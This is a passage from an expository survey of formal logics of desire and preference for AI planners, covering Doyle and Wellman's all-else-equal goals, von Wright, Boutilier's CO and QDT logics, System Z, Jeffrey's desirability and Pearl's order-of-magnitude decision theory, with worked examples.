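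An agent can desire something without desiring what logically follows from it, so splitting a goal into parts is less safe than joining goals together. Doyle and colleagues consider an agent that ranks p ∧ q best, then neither, then p alone, then q alone. For example, let p be "I sell my house" and q "I buy another one". The agent most wants to do both. If it can't, it would rather stay where it is than sell and have to rent, and it least wants to own two houses it can't afford. Then p ∧ q is a desire because it is true only in the best outcome. But p is not a desire, since without q the agent prefers not to sell, and neither is q, since without p it prefers not to buy.

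A planner that divides p ∧ q into two subgoals does no harm if it achieves both. But if it sells the house and then fails to find another, its owner is worse off than if it had done nothing. Splitting a disjunction can also mislead. The qualified goal of the previous section, "I am out of the rain or I have my coat on", is a desire, but "I have my coat on" is not a desire by itself. An agent that adopted it as a separate goal would wear the coat on dry days.

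Doyle and Wellman don't want programmers to abandon subgoals. They remark that someone looking for the tallest, smartest Patagonians could reasonably start with the tallest and the smartest. But they argue that splitting a goal into subgoals either risks choices that conflict with the agent's preferences or adds an assumption about those preferences, which the designer should state. Preferential independence is one such assumption. If the agent's preference about selling didn't depend on whether it bought, and its preference about buying didn't depend on whether it sold, both halves of the house plan would be desires.

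### How desires depend on what is possible

The desire for a coat given rain is an example of *restricted desire*. Doyle and colleagues define p ≥ q given r in the same way as p ≥ q, but ignore outcomes in which r is false. When r shares no atoms with p or q, p ∧ r ≥ q ∧ r is a stronger claim than p ≥ q given r, because it may also compare outcomes that make r true in different ways.

In the previous section, if a proposition was not a goal, its negation was a strict goal under some restriction. Theorem 27 extends this to any two sentences p and q. If p ≥ q fails, then q > p holds given some r. The proof uses the fact that when p ≥ q fails, some outcome with q but not p is better than some outcome with p but not q. If r is true in exactly these two outcomes, the only remaining comparison favours q, so q > p holds given r.

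The proof assumes that if one outcome is not at least as good as another, the other is better. This requires a complete preference order, which Doyle and colleagues don't assume. An agent that can't compare wearing a coat with not wearing one, in any weather, is a counterexample. If p stands for wearing a coat, p is not a desire for this agent, yet no restriction makes ¬p a strict desire. Doyle and Wellman's 1994 version avoids the problem by requiring a complete order.

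New information can thus change an agent's desires while its ranking of outcomes stays the same. That is plausible for the coat, but less so for the rain. If the agent becomes certain that it is in the rain, no dry outcomes remain to compare with the wet ones, so being dry stops being a strict desire, yet a person caught in the rain still wants to be dry. To avoid this result, r has to describe the outcomes the agent could still reach and leave out present facts that the agent could change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar dispute about whether someone who has become wealthy still desires wealth. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, that desire may no longer apply.

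### Von Wright's logic of preference

Doyle and colleagues wrote that formal theories of desire had been "conspicuously absent" from both artificial intelligence and philosophy. They cite a 1986 essay by J. Marks on the need for a theory of desire, but no earlier logic of preference. Halldén's 1957 system already included the p-without-q test as a postulate, under which p is better than q exactly when p ∧ ¬q is better than q ∧ ¬p. He also derived contraposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences credits Halldén and von Wright with the first complete systems of preference logic.

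In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), von Wright explained the test through changes to the agent's situation. According to the encyclopedia's entry on preference logic, he distinguished four cases in which an agent prefers p to q:

- If it has both, it would sooner lose q than lose p.
- If it has only p, it would sooner stay as it is than exchange p for q.
- If it has only q, it would sooner make the exchange than stay as it is.
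- If it has neither, it would sooner gain p than gain q.

In every case the agent chooses between p without q and q without p. The 1991 definition has the same structure, since for every outcome m it compares m modified to satisfy p ∧ ¬q with m modified to satisfy ¬p ∧ q.

Von Wright's way of keeping all else equal, which he called amplification, also appears in this logic. For any atom r that occurs in neither p nor q, he held that p is preferred to q exactly when p ∧ r is preferred to q ∧ r and p ∧ ¬r is preferred to q ∧ ¬r. Doyle and colleagues prove the two directions of this equivalence as separate theorems, one of which is refinement.

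Von Wright gave a procedure for rewriting preference statements until one can see whether they are logically true, but he gave no models that determine when such a statement is true. In the encyclopedia's example, if p is preferred to ¬p, and ¬q to q, then p is preferred to q. Amplification turns the premises into four comparisons. Two of them rank p ∧ ¬q above ¬p ∧ ¬q, and ¬p ∧ ¬q above ¬p ∧ q, so the conclusion follows by transitivity. Theorem 17 gives the weak version by making the two desired propositions false one after the other.

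Von Wright treats an atom as relevant to a formula if it occurs there, even when it doesn't affect the formula's truth. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman correct this with their notion of support. Von Wright also assumes transitivity as a general principle, whereas they show that relative desire is transitive only under certain conditions.

Logicians disagreed about several of von Wright's other principles. One divides a preference involving "or" into separate preferences, so that someone who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train prefers flying to taking a bus and also prefers flying to taking a train. Hansson (1968) argued in *Fundamental axioms for preference relations* that such principles have consequences too peculiar to accept, except perhaps in very restricted contexts.

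The p-without-q test is also disputed. Van Benthem and colleagues translated it into their own logic, where a preference for p over q compares every world with p to every world with q. The test failed there in one direction, because a single world with both p and q is enough to refute it. They also cite Jennings's conclusion that the test is a principle of choice, not of preference. That conclusion hardly counts against using the test for planners, because planners have to choose.

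Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, came even closer to the 1991 logic. He based preferences between states of affairs on preferences between possible worlds, and required the preference to hold for every pair of worlds that differ only in those two states. He also considered defining a good state as one preferred to its contradictory, all else equal. Apart from the word "good", this is essentially strict desire. He found that it conflicts with several deep intuitions about value, and thought a better definition would compare states with one that has no value at all. One difficulty is that not having a toothache would count as good merely because having one is bad. This is not a problem for a theory of desire, since wanting not to have a toothache is an ordinary desire.

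The claim that no theory of desire existed is therefore wrong about philosophy, unless a logic of preference doesn't count as one. Doyle and colleagues can't easily exclude it, since they define desire in terms of preference. In 1994 Doyle and Wellman acknowledged that the 1991 definition was "very similar" to von Wright's. They added that he had not addressed the difficulty of specifying "all else", and that without a better account of it the logic supports only the simplest inferences. The contribution of Doyle and colleagues was the application to planning, namely the theorems on sets of desires and the finding that a planner can split a desire into parts that its agent does not want.

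## Preference in the best cases: Boutilier's conditional logic

A relative desire has to hold in every circumstance, so a single exception refutes it, but people's instructions usually have exceptions. In one of Boutilier's examples, a firm prefers to deliver parts within 24 hours, but not if the customer's account is past due, unless the customer is sufficiently important. Boutilier wanted an agent to be able to accept all these preferences at once. In his logic, a preference describes only the best outcomes in the stated circumstances, so it may not hold in more specific ones.

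### The logic CO

Boutilier's basic logic, CO, uses the two modal operators introduced earlier: □, which covers the worlds at least as good as a given one, and a second operator, ■, which covers the worse ones. Let "everywhere a" abbreviate □a ∧ ■a, and let "somewhere a" mean that ¬a is not true everywhere. Boutilier builds ideal preference, I(B|A), from these parts:

I(B|A) = everywhere ¬A, or somewhere (A ∧ □(A → B)).

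This means that either A is never true, or there is a world where A is true and B is true both there and in every other world at least as good where A is true. More simply, B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. Boutilier reads the formula as "ideally B, given A".

The first half of the formula makes the statement true by convention when A is impossible. The second half does not refer to "the best worlds" because an infinite ranking may not have any. For example, if a parcel could always arrive a little sooner, and sooner is always better, no delivery is best. With finitely many outcomes there is always a best one, so the simpler reading in terms of the best worlds is enough. Without a condition, I(B) means that B is true in all the best worlds.

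The raincoat ranking, from best to worst, was (1) dry without a coat, (2) dry with one, (3) in the rain with one, and (4) in the rain without one. Let p stand for wearing the coat and q for standing in the rain. The best world has neither coat nor rain, so I(¬p) and I(¬q) both hold. For I(p|q), we need a world that satisfies the second half of the formula, and world 3 does. It is the only rainy world among the first three, and the agent wears its coat there, so in all three worlds the agent has its coat on if it is in the rain. "Ideally a coat, given rain" therefore holds alongside "ideally no coat".

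Boutilier also counts a proposition A as at least as good as a proposition B when the best A-world is at least as good as the best B-world. The best world with a coat is in second place and the best world with rain is in third, so the coat ranks above the rain.

| Statement | All else equal | In the best worlds |
|---|---|---|
| out of the rain | strict goal | ideal |
| no coat | not a goal | ideal |
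| coat | not a goal | not ideal |
| coat, given rain | strict goal | ideal |
| coat over rain | holds strictly | holds strictly |

The two approaches disagree only about going without the coat. Under the all-else-equal definition, the rainy outcomes prevent it from being a goal, while in CO it is still a goal, with the rainy outcomes as exceptions. In general, if an agent strictly prefers B to its negation in every context, then B is ideal, because making B true would improve any world where it is false. The coat example shows that the converse is false.

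Boutilier's comparison of best worlds is always transitive, unlike relative desire, which failed to be transitive because "true" could link standing in the rain to staying out of it. Here the first link fails, because the best world where "true" holds is place 1, which puts "true" strictly above standing in the rain.

### Preferences that follow from other preferences

Suppose a user tells an agent that ideally the user has no umbrella, I(¬U), and that ideally the user has one if it rains, I(U|R). Neither statement expresses a preference about the weather, but together they imply I(¬R), "ideally no rain". If one of the best worlds were rainy, it would also be one of the best rainy worlds, so the user would have an umbrella in it. But by the first statement, the user has no umbrella in any of the best worlds, so none of them can be rainy.

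A slightly weaker premise is enough. Boutilier says that an agent *tolerates* B given A, written T(B|A), when ¬B is not ideal given A. By a theorem of CO, if C is ideal given A, and the agent tolerates ¬C given A and B together, then ¬B is ideal given A. So "ideally no rain" follows even if the user only tolerates an umbrella in the rain.

Suppose a farmer in a drought wants rain but dislikes carrying an umbrella. The farmer's best worlds are rainy ones with an umbrella, so I(¬U), "ideally no umbrella", is false for the farmer. The farmer's dislike is expressed by I(¬U|¬R), "ideally no umbrella, given no rain", which implies nothing about the weather when combined with I(U|R). An agent that represented "I'd rather not carry an umbrella" as I(¬U) would combine it with I(U|R) and wrongly conclude that the farmer wants dry weather.

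Boutilier's car example shows how easily people leave out such conditions. Let D mean that the user drives to work, and suppose the user doesn't want an umbrella when driving in the rain (I(¬U|R ∧ D)). The same argument, applied to the rainy worlds, shows that this and I(U|R) together imply I(¬D|R), "ideally I walk, given rain".

A user who would rather drive when it rains will instead want to assert I(D|R), but this contradicts I(U|R) and I(¬U|R ∧ D) as long as rain is possible. By I(D|R), the user drives in all the best rainy worlds. These are then also the best worlds in which it rains and the user drives, so the user has no umbrella in them by I(¬U|R ∧ D), but has one by I(U|R).

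Yet someone who likes to drive in the rain can say "I want my umbrella if it's raining" without sounding inconsistent. Boutilier explains that the speaker usually can't drive and expects to walk, so the intended statement is I(U|R ∧ ¬D), with ¬D left unspoken. The best rainy worlds can then be those where the speaker drives without an umbrella, followed by those where they walk with one, and then those where they walk without one. Boutilier calls such a statement an expected preference and adds a second ranking of worlds, by how normal they are, to analyse it.

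This explanation is plausible, but in practice someone has to notice the missing condition before the agent starts reasoning. If the agent translated all the user's sentences literally, its premises would be inconsistent, and in CO, as in classical logic, anything follows from inconsistent premises.

A speaker may also mean something much stronger than an ideal preference. Boutilier calls a preference for C *strict* when every world with C is better than every world without it, which he writes as everywhere (C → □C). The raincoat agent has a strict preference for being out of the rain, since places 1 and 2 are both above places 3 and 4. Strict preference is a stronger form of absolute desire. Where two absolute desires for independent things would force indifference, two strict preferences contradict each other, because achieving only the first would have to be both better and worse than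 achieving only the second. Boutilier mentions that one can give such preferences priorities.

### From conditional preferences to actual ones

To act on a conditional preference, an agent has to combine it with facts. The obvious rule, *factual detachment*, lets the agent infer I(B) from I(B|A) and A, but it is not valid in CO. At place 3 in the raincoat ranking, it is raining and a coat is ideal given rain, but a coat is not unconditionally ideal because the agent has no coat in the best world. Ideal preferences describe the whole ranking, which rain does not change.

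Boutilier also leaves the rule out because it would make exceptions impossible. Suppose the user prefers an umbrella when it rains but no umbrella when driving in the rain, and the user is now driving in the rain. Factual detachment would give "ideally an umbrella" from the rain alone and "ideally no umbrella" from the rain and the driving together, which contradict each other. In classical logic an extra fact never cancels a conclusion, so the agent could not drop the first conclusion on learning that the user is driving.

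The same question had come up in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In 1969 Hansson, the critic of von Wright's principles, published a semantics on which B is obligatory given A when B is true in all the best A-worlds. In *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, Boutilier proves that the valid statements about I in CO are exactly those of Hansson's system DSDL3, and that CO provides the axioms for DSDL3 that Hansson did not give. Hansson assumed that best A-worlds exist whenever A is possible, but this assumption does not change which statements are valid.

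Boutilier also proves that the □ operator alone can express these statements, although many logicians had thought that no one-place operator could express conditional obligations. In his logic, □ means "true in every world at least as good as this one", and the whole formula, not □ itself, expresses the obligation. A weaker modal logic, S4, would allow the ordering of worlds to be incomplete.

According to Boutilier, Loewer and Belzer had objected in 1983 that a semantics of this kind provides "no way of inferring actual obligations from conditional ones". An example that he takes from them, a version of what philosophers call Chisholm's paradox, illustrates the difficulty:

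- Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother.
- If she buys the ticket, she ought to call to say she is coming.
- If she doesn't buy it, she ought not to call.
- She doesn't buy it.

CO can represent all four statements consistently. The first two imply that ideally Arabella calls, because CO has the rule that I(A) and I(B|A) imply I(B). CO lacks factual detachment, which would add that ideally she doesn't call, so a logic of this kind cannot contain both rules. But Arabella isn't going, so surely she ought not to call, and the objection is that this conclusion cannot be derived in the logic.

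Boutilier replies that an agent should look for the best worlds among those that fit the facts. Let KB, the agent's knowledge base, contain both the conditional preferences and the known facts. An agent's actual preferences are then the sentences a for which I(a|KB) is a theorem of CO. In any ranking that fits the conditional statements about Arabella, the worlds that satisfy KB are those in which she has no ticket, and she does not call in the best of these. In a ranking that doesn't fit them, no world satisfies KB, and I(a|KB) holds by convention. The conclusion that she should not call is therefore provable.

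This reply answers the complaint about inference, though CO still has no sentence meaning that Arabella actually ought not to call. This gap matters more to a philosopher than to the designer of an agent, since an agent can act only on what it knows. The reply also treats every known fact as fixed. If the ticket office is still open, Arabella should buy the ticket and call. Boutilier recognizes this and recommends acting on I(B|A) only when A is fixed or beyond the agent's control. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, also set out to repair deontic logic, but he did so by deriving statements of the form "you ought to do A, if C" from beliefs and utilities.

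### Irrelevant facts and System Z

Once exceptions are possible, any additional fact might create one. Boutilier imagines an agent told to paint blemished parts. If it knows only that a part is blemished, it can derive that it should paint the part, but it can no longer derive this after learning that the part is going to a particular warehouse. Nobody has stated an exception for that warehouse, but one would be consistent with everything the agent knows.

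A similar problem arises when the agent must choose how to carry out the instruction. Suppose it must move some equipment to one of three places to paint the part. For each place, it is consistent that the agent ideally does not paint the part by moving the equipment there. The agent cannot show that any particular move is tolerable, so it cannot decide what to do.

An explicit statement that sending blemished parts to that warehouse is tolerable would solve the first problem, because the theorem about toleration would then let the agent conclude that it should paint the part. But a user would have to make such statements for every irrelevant fact, and for combinations of them. Boutilier therefore proposes to fill the gaps with System Z, a method that Pearl developed for default reasoning, which uses rules that have exceptions (for example, "birds fly"). System Z assumes that every world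 is as good as the stated preferences allow.

The method first sorts the preferences into levels. A world violates I(B|A) if A is true in it and B is false. I(B|A) goes on the first level if there is a world with A and B that violates none of the other preferences. The method then sets the first level aside and sorts the remaining preferences in the same way. A world that violates nothing goes at the top of the ranking, a world that violates only first-level preferences goes one step down, and a world that violates a second-level preference goes two steps down.

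Take the preferences I(¬p) and I(p|q) from the raincoat example. Being dry without a coat complies with the first and violates neither, so I(¬p) is on the first level. Any world that complies with I(p|q) has a coat in it and violates I(¬p), so I(p|q) is on the second level. The ranking is as follows:

| Step | Outcomes | Violated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| top | dry, no coat | none |
| one down | dry, with coat; in the rain, with coat | ideally no coat |
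| two down | in the rain, no coat | ideally a coat, given rain |

This is the original ranking except for the tie in the middle. A third preference, I(¬q|p), "ideally out of the rain, given a coat", breaks the tie. If all four outcomes are possible, CO then determines the whole ranking even without System Z, just as the three all-else-equal preferences did.

Given the instruction about blemished parts, System Z ranks every world at the top except those with a blemished, unpainted part. The agent should therefore paint the part whichever warehouse it is going to, and may move the equipment to any of the three places. System Z always gives a unique ranking for a set of simple conditional preferences. Boutilier notes that Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl found algorithms that can often compute System Z's conclusions efficiently.

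The assumption sometimes ranks outcomes too high. In the ranking for Arabella, visiting her grandmother without calling is as good as staying home and not calling. Nobody stated how bad an unannounced visit would be, so System Z ranks it as high as possible.

A more serious failure is that if I(A) and I(B) are independent and B turns out to be false, System Z makes the agent tolerate both A and ¬A. Suppose an agent ideally stays out of the rain and ideally has a dog without fleas. Both preferences are on the first level, so a world that violates both ranks the same as a world that violates only one. If the dog has fleas, the agent becomes indifferent between standing in the rain and staying dry. All-else-equal goals avoid this, because the agent prefers being dry to being wet whether or not the dog has fleas.

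Boutilier suggests modifying System Z to count violations, so that a world with one violation ranks above a world with two. This restores the agent's preference for staying dry, but it also makes rain without fleas exactly as bad as fleas without rain, even though the user has given no information about which is worse. Wellman and Doyle's goals left those two outcomes unranked.

### Preference or indifference by default

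Pearl himself did not want to use System Z's assumption for preferences. Boutilier says that Tan and Pearl (1994) argued in *Specification and Evaluation of Preferences Under Uncertainty* that worlds should by default move towards indifference, not towards preference. In the example of the blemished part, if the instruction to paint is the only one, System Z ranks a world in which the warehouse burns down among the very best, as long as it has no blemished, unpainted part. It seems more sensible to treat what the user hasn't mentioned as neither good nor bad.

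Boutilier's first answer is that CO has no neutral point. A world can be better or worse than other worlds, but not good, bad or neutral on its own. He adds that classical decision theory doesn't have one either.

His second answer concerns what the agent will do. Suppose the only stated preference is I(A|C), and C is true. Under System Z, the best C-worlds are all the worlds in which A and C are both true, so the agent may achieve A in any way. If a default other than System Z excluded some of these worlds from the best ones, the agent would also have to do something the user never asked for, such as avoiding one of the three places for the equipment. By ranking worlds as highly as possible, System Z makes the agent indifferent about most propositions, accepting both a and ¬a whenever no stated preference concerns a.

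This is a good reason not to invent distinctions among the ways of following an instruction, but it counts less clearly against Tan and Pearl. A default of indifference could also leave all the worlds with A and C tied, and the agent would then follow the instruction in the same way under either default. Indifference would not protect the warehouse either, because an agent that regards a fire as neither good nor bad has no more reason to prevent one than an agent that ranks it among the best outcomes.

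Unlike Boutilier's logic, Tan and Pearl's *Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994) also lets a user state how strongly they desire something under a given condition. It revises the earlier semantics so that a more specific desire can override a general one. Boutilier's conditionals already allow this, because the best worlds under a more specific condition need not be among the best under the general one.

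### All else equal and all else normal

Preferences in Doyle, Shoham and Wellman's logic hold all else equal, while those in Boutilier's hold "all else normal". "Normal" here means that nothing has happened to rule out the best worlds, not that those worlds are likely. On the all-else-equal reading, the wine drinker's preference for red needed a specially chosen equivalence relation to handle poisoned glasses. In CO he can say "ideally red" and "ideally white, given that only the red is poisoned". The second statement is an exception to the first, and together they imply that ideally the red is not the only poisoned wine.

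CO also avoids the main objection to the all-else-equal definition, which is that it depends on how one describes the outcomes. Whether I(p) holds depends only on the ranking and on which worlds have a coat in them. The choice of attributes can't affect it, because CO doesn't hold any attributes fixed.

Ideal preferences, however, give little information about worlds below the best. In CO alone, "ideally out of the rain" and "ideally no fleas" do not imply any preference about the rain for an agent whose dog has fleas. The user has to state that preference separately or derive it with a method such as System Z. An all-else-equal preference, by contrast, applies to good and bad outcomes alike.

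Compound goals also behave differently in CO. In the house example, selling the house and buying another was a desire all else equal, but selling it was not. In CO both are ideal, because every consequence of an ideal proposition is ideal. Boutilier discusses an odder result of this rule, which is that if it is ideal that you help someone, it is also ideal that you help or kill them. He answers that the statement describes the best worlds and is not advice on how to reach them. Killing the person would presumably take you out of the best worlds.

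This answer is logically correct, but a planner that treats "ideally I sell the house" as a separate goal risks leaving its owner without a home. "Ideally I don't sell, given that I can't buy" also holds in the ranking, and the planner has to use that conditional preference when it applies. Similarly, an agent that leaves its raincoat at home because "ideally no coat" holds will get its best outcome if the weather stays dry and its worst if it rains, and it can't tell from the preference order alone which to expect.

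## Deciding what to pursue under uncertainty and limited control

An agent deciding whether to take a raincoat needs some idea of whether it will rain. It also needs to know what it can control, since it can put on a coat but can't stop the rain. Boutilier extended CO to cover both. In the extended logic, QDT (from "qualitative decision theory"), an agent derives its goals from preferences, expectations and facts without using numbers.

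### A second order of worlds

QDT keeps the preference order of CO and adds a *normality order*, which ranks worlds by how expected they are. Boutilier gives each order its own pair of modal operators. Because both orders rank the same worlds, an extra axiom links the two pairs by requiring that whatever is true everywhere in one order is true everywhere in the other.

The new operators define the default rule A ⇒ B, "normally B, given A", the way the old ones define I(B|A), "ideally B, given A". The rule holds when B is true in all the most normal worlds where A is true. Like ideal preferences, default rules can have exceptions, and System Z can complete either the preference ordering or the normality ordering when it is only partly specified.

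Suppose the raincoat agent knows that the sky is overcast and that it normally rains in such weather. In CO, the agent's actual preferences are whatever is ideal given its facts. The best overcast worlds are the dry ones where the agent has no coat, so it would leave its coat at home even though it normally rains in such weather.

Boutilier therefore has the agent draw its default conclusions first. The *default closure* of a set of facts contains every sentence that is true in all the most normal worlds that fit the facts. Here it contains "it rains", and the agent wears its coat in the best overcast and rainy worlds. If the agent learns that the day is dry, the closure no longer contains "it rains", and wearing the coat is no longer ideal.

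### Leaving out what the agent cannot change

The default closure is still not the right basis for goals, because everything in it is ideal given itself, so "it rains" would count as a goal. Boutilier divides the basic statements into those the agent controls and those it doesn't. In his simple model of action, the agent can make any controllable statement true or false without changing any other statement. Wearing the coat is controllable. In this example, the agent has to go out, so the weather alone determines whether it stands in the rain.

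A compound proposition is *controllable* if the agent can make it true and can also make it false, however the uncontrollable statements turn out. It is *influenceable* if the agent can do this for at least one outcome of those statements. "I am out of the rain or I have my coat on" is influenceable but not controllable, because the agent can't make it false in dry weather.

An agent that has a belief about every uncontrollable statement can now derive its goals in four steps:

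1. Add to the known facts everything that normally follows from them.
2. Keep only the beliefs that the agent cannot influence.
3. Find the most preferred worlds in which all of these beliefs are true.
4. Adopt as goals the controllable propositions that are true in all of those worlds.

Boutilier illustrates the procedure with an office robot that must prepare a room before its user arrives. The user wants tea and a high thermostat setting when it rains, and coffee and a low setting otherwise. The drink matters more than the thermostat setting, and having both drinks is as good as having only the right one. The robot controls the drinks and the thermostat, and it knows that an overcast sky normally means rain.

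| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| known facts | overcast, no coffee, no tea, thermostat low |
| after step 1 | the same, and rain |
| after step 2 | overcast, rain |
| best worlds | tea, thermostat high, with or without coffee |
| goals | tea, thermostat high |

Without step 2, the robot would do nothing. After step 1, it has a belief about whether each of the five basic statements is true, so only the present situation fits its beliefs. A low thermostat would then be ideal simply because the thermostat is low.

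However, the robot can't ignore the controllable facts from the start, because they may be evidence about the weather. In a variant of the example, an overcast sky means rain only if the thermostat is already high, because the user turned it up the night before, expecting rain. The robot must use the thermostat setting to predict the rain before it treats the setting as something to change.

These steps let Boutilier define exactly what an expected preference such as "I want my umbrella if it's raining" means. An umbrella is ideal given everything the speaker expects, and cannot influence, when it rains. An agent can also use the remark to infer what the user expects. If the agent knows that the user ideally drives when it rains, and ideally has no umbrella when driving in the rain, it can conclude that the user normally doesn't drive in the rain. Otherwise the user would expect to be able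 to drive, and the best remaining worlds would have no umbrella.

The procedure requires the agent to know what it controls before it plans, although planning may be the only way to find out. Boutilier accepts this circularity. His agent starts with a rough idea of its abilities, derives a goal and passes it to a planner. If the planner finds that two parts of the goal can't be achieved together, the agent adds that fact and derives a new goal.

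### When the weather is unknown

Now suppose the agent does not know whether it will rain. The best worlds that fit its beliefs are dry ones without a coat, so the four steps would make going without the coat a goal. Boutilier regards this as only one possible attitude to uncertainty. An *optimistic* agent compares actions by their best possible outcomes, a rule decision theorists call maximax, and he proves that its goals are exactly those the four steps give. A *cautious* agent compares actions by their worst possible outcomes, a rule called maximin.

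The table uses the original utilities for the four raincoat outcomes, from 3 for being dry without a coat down to 0 for being in the rain without one. The chance of rain is r, with or without the coat.

| Action | If dry | If rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| coat | 2 | 1 | 2(1 − r) + r = 2 − r |
| no coat | 3 | 0 | 3(1 − r) = 3 − 3r |

The optimistic agent compares 3 with 2 and goes without the coat. The cautious agent compares 1 with 0 and wears it. An agent that maximizes expected utility wears the coat exactly when 2 − r > 3 − 3r, that is, when r > 1/2.

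This threshold depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which the preference order doesn't determine. The utilities 11, 10, 9 and 0 give the same order but make getting wet without a coat much worse, so the agent should wear the coat whenever r is above 1/10. The optimistic and cautious choices would be the same for any utilities with this order, which is why Boutilier can use them without numbers. They also stay the same for every value of r, so a cautious agent that considers rain possible wears its coat whether the chance of rain is 90% or 1%.

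Boutilier suggests optimism when a cooperative agent determines the uncontrollable facts, and caution when an adversary does. When neither does, as with the weather, he recommends that a cautious agent choose, among the actions with equally good worst outcomes, one that could turn out better. This advice only breaks ties, so the agent would still wear its coat, because the worst outcome without it is worse.

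Optimistic choices are also easier to compute. The agent can go through the controllable statements one at a time, checking at each step whether the choices so far still allow a best outcome. With twenty controllable statements, it needs at most twenty checks, while a cautious agent in the worst case has to compare all the combinations, of which there are more than a million. But if some combination of actions guarantees a best outcome whatever the unknown facts are, every cautious choice guarantees one too.

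### Jeffrey's desirability

The expected utilities in the table give a number to the proposition "I wear a coat", although it is true in two different outcomes. Richard Jeffrey extended this treatment to every proposition in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The *desirability* of a proposition φ is the average utility of the outcomes in which φ is true, weighted by how probable each is given φ:

U(φ) = Σ P(ω|φ) U(ω).

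Ranking propositions by desirability, meaning expected utility given that the proposition is true, is another solution to the lifting problem. Boutilier compares two propositions by their best worlds, so "no coat" always ranks above "coat", whereas their order by desirability depends on the chance of rain. The weather also has a desirability, even though nobody chooses it. Suppose the utilities are 3 for no coat and no rain, 2 for a coat and no rain, 1 for a coat in the rain, and 0 for no coat in the rain. The desirability of rain is then the probability that the agent has its coat on if it rains. This is at most 1, while the desirability of no rain is at least 2.

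According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox rule is to choose the option with the greatest expected desirability. But decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2022) describes Jeffrey's agents as choosing acts that would be evidence of good results. Causal decision theorists object that Jeffrey doesn't properly separate what an act causes from what it merely indicates.

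The coat example shows the difference. Suppose the agent has worn its coat on half of all days, and that it rained on 90% of those days and on 30% of the others. If the agent uses these frequencies in Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of taking the coat is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and that of going without it is 3 − 3 × 0.3 = 2.1, so it leaves the coat at home. But leaving the coat at home doesn't affect the weather. It rains on 60% of days overall, and if the agent uses that probability for both options, taking the coat is worth 1.4 and going without it 1.2, so taking it is better. The two calculations agree if the agent already knows whatever made it take the coat in the past, such as the look of the sky, because its choice then gives no further evidence about the weather.

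Pearl makes a similar distinction with wet ground in a drought. Finding the ground wet suggests it has rained, but watering the ground does not, so a proposition's value can depend on how it came to be true. He adds that the formula treats the agent as passive once φ is true. If φ is "Joe went to get his gun", the average includes outcomes the agent could still avoid by leaving in a taxi.

### The freeway

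The QDT agent treats its default conclusions as certain when it looks for the best worlds. Boutilier himself points out the danger. Someone who runs across a freeway will normally reach the other side safely, five minutes earlier than by using the crosswalk. A QDT agent would therefore run, however bad an accident would be, because it considers only the most normal worlds, and in those it isn't hit by a car.

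Boutilier defends the procedure for cases in which users can't say how likelihoods compare with utilities. He also thinks that people usually consider how bad an error would be when they state a default. This is sometimes true, but the designer can't rely on it. "Runners normally get across" is a reasonable belief that becomes dangerous only when an agent acts on it as if it were certain.

He then works out when the procedure is safe. Assume that the beliefs the agent keeps after step 2 are all true with probability at least 1 − ε. Let δ be the smallest utility gap between neighbouring levels of the preference order, and Δ the utility gap between the top and bottom levels. A *goal set* is a set of actions that achieves all the agent's goals if its beliefs are true.

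If the beliefs are true, a goal set does better than any action that isn't a goal set by at least δ. If they are false, it does worse by at most Δ. So a goal set is at least as good in expected utility as any such action whenever

δ(1 − ε) ≥ εΔ.

With a gap of 1 and a range of 10,000, this becomes 1 − ε ≥ 10,000ε, so ε can be at most 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. For the freeway, suppose running across safely is worth 10,000, using the crosswalk 9,999 and being hit 0. Calculating directly, running is better only if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 10,000, which is almost the same limit.

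In other cases the bound is stricter than necessary. If dry weather is the default in the raincoat example, the gap is 1 and the range is 3, so the bound guarantees that going without the coat is right when the chance of rain is at most 1/4, although the actual limit is 1/2.

The ε in this bound also applies to all the retained beliefs together. Ten independent defaults that are each 99% reliable are all true only about 90% of the time. Since δ is the smallest gap in the order, one trivial preference can make the condition much harder to meet.

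Even when the condition holds, one goal set can be better than another. The office robot achieves its goals by bringing tea, with or without coffee. If the weather might stay dry, bringing both is better because the user will want coffee if it does. But the robot has assumed rain, so it has no reason to prefer bringing both. Under Boutilier's other bound, which covers this case, the expected utility of any goal set is within εΔ of the best possible.

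### Surprise and utility on one scale

Pearl's 1993 theory can handle the freeway example because it weighs how bad an outcome is against how surprising it is. Pearl takes a very small number ε (not the ε in Boutilier's bound) and gives each world two integers. The first, κ, is the world's degree of surprise, and its probability is roughly ε^κ. The second, μ, is its utility rank. Rank +i means a utility of roughly 1/ε^i, rank −i means roughly −1/ε^i, and rank 0 means "bearable".

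Multiplying a probability by a utility then amounts to subtracting the surprise κ from the rank i. To evaluate an action, one finds n⁺, the largest value of i − κ among its good outcomes, and n⁻, the largest among its bad outcomes. Neither can fall below 0. If n⁺ and n⁻ are equal and above 0, the action could lead to a triumph or a disaster of the same order, and Pearl calls its rank ambiguous. He suggests that a risk-averse agent treat such an action as a disaster.

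In the freeway example, let ε be 1/100. Suppose being hit has surprise 2 (a probability of about 1 in 10,000) and rank −3 (a utility of about −1,000,000). Then n⁻ is 3 − 2 = 1. Saving five minutes is a benefit of rank 0, so n⁺ is 0 and running has rank −1, a loss of about 100. Using the crosswalk has rank 0. In Pearl's theory, you ought to do something if doing it has a higher rank than leaving the matter open, so you ought to use the crosswalk.

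The result can change if the agent has an important deadline. Suppose meeting it has rank +2, or about 10,000, and the agent can meet it only by running. Running is then worth about 10,000 − 100 = 9,900, which is still of rank +2, so the agent ought to run.

Pearl's printed formula does not quite give this result. When n⁺ and n⁻ differ, it sets the overall rank to n⁺ − n⁻, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. Running would then tie with a perfectly safe option worth only about 100. *An Order of Magnitude Calculus* (Wilson, 2013) develops rules for such arithmetic and uses them to justify an amended version of Pearl's theory. Under these rules, the sum of two quantities of different orders has the order and sign of the larger one. The rank should therefore be n⁺ if n⁺ is larger, and −n⁻ if n⁻ is larger. If the two quantities have the same order and opposite signs, the sign of the sum is undetermined,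 which corresponds to Pearl's ambiguous case.

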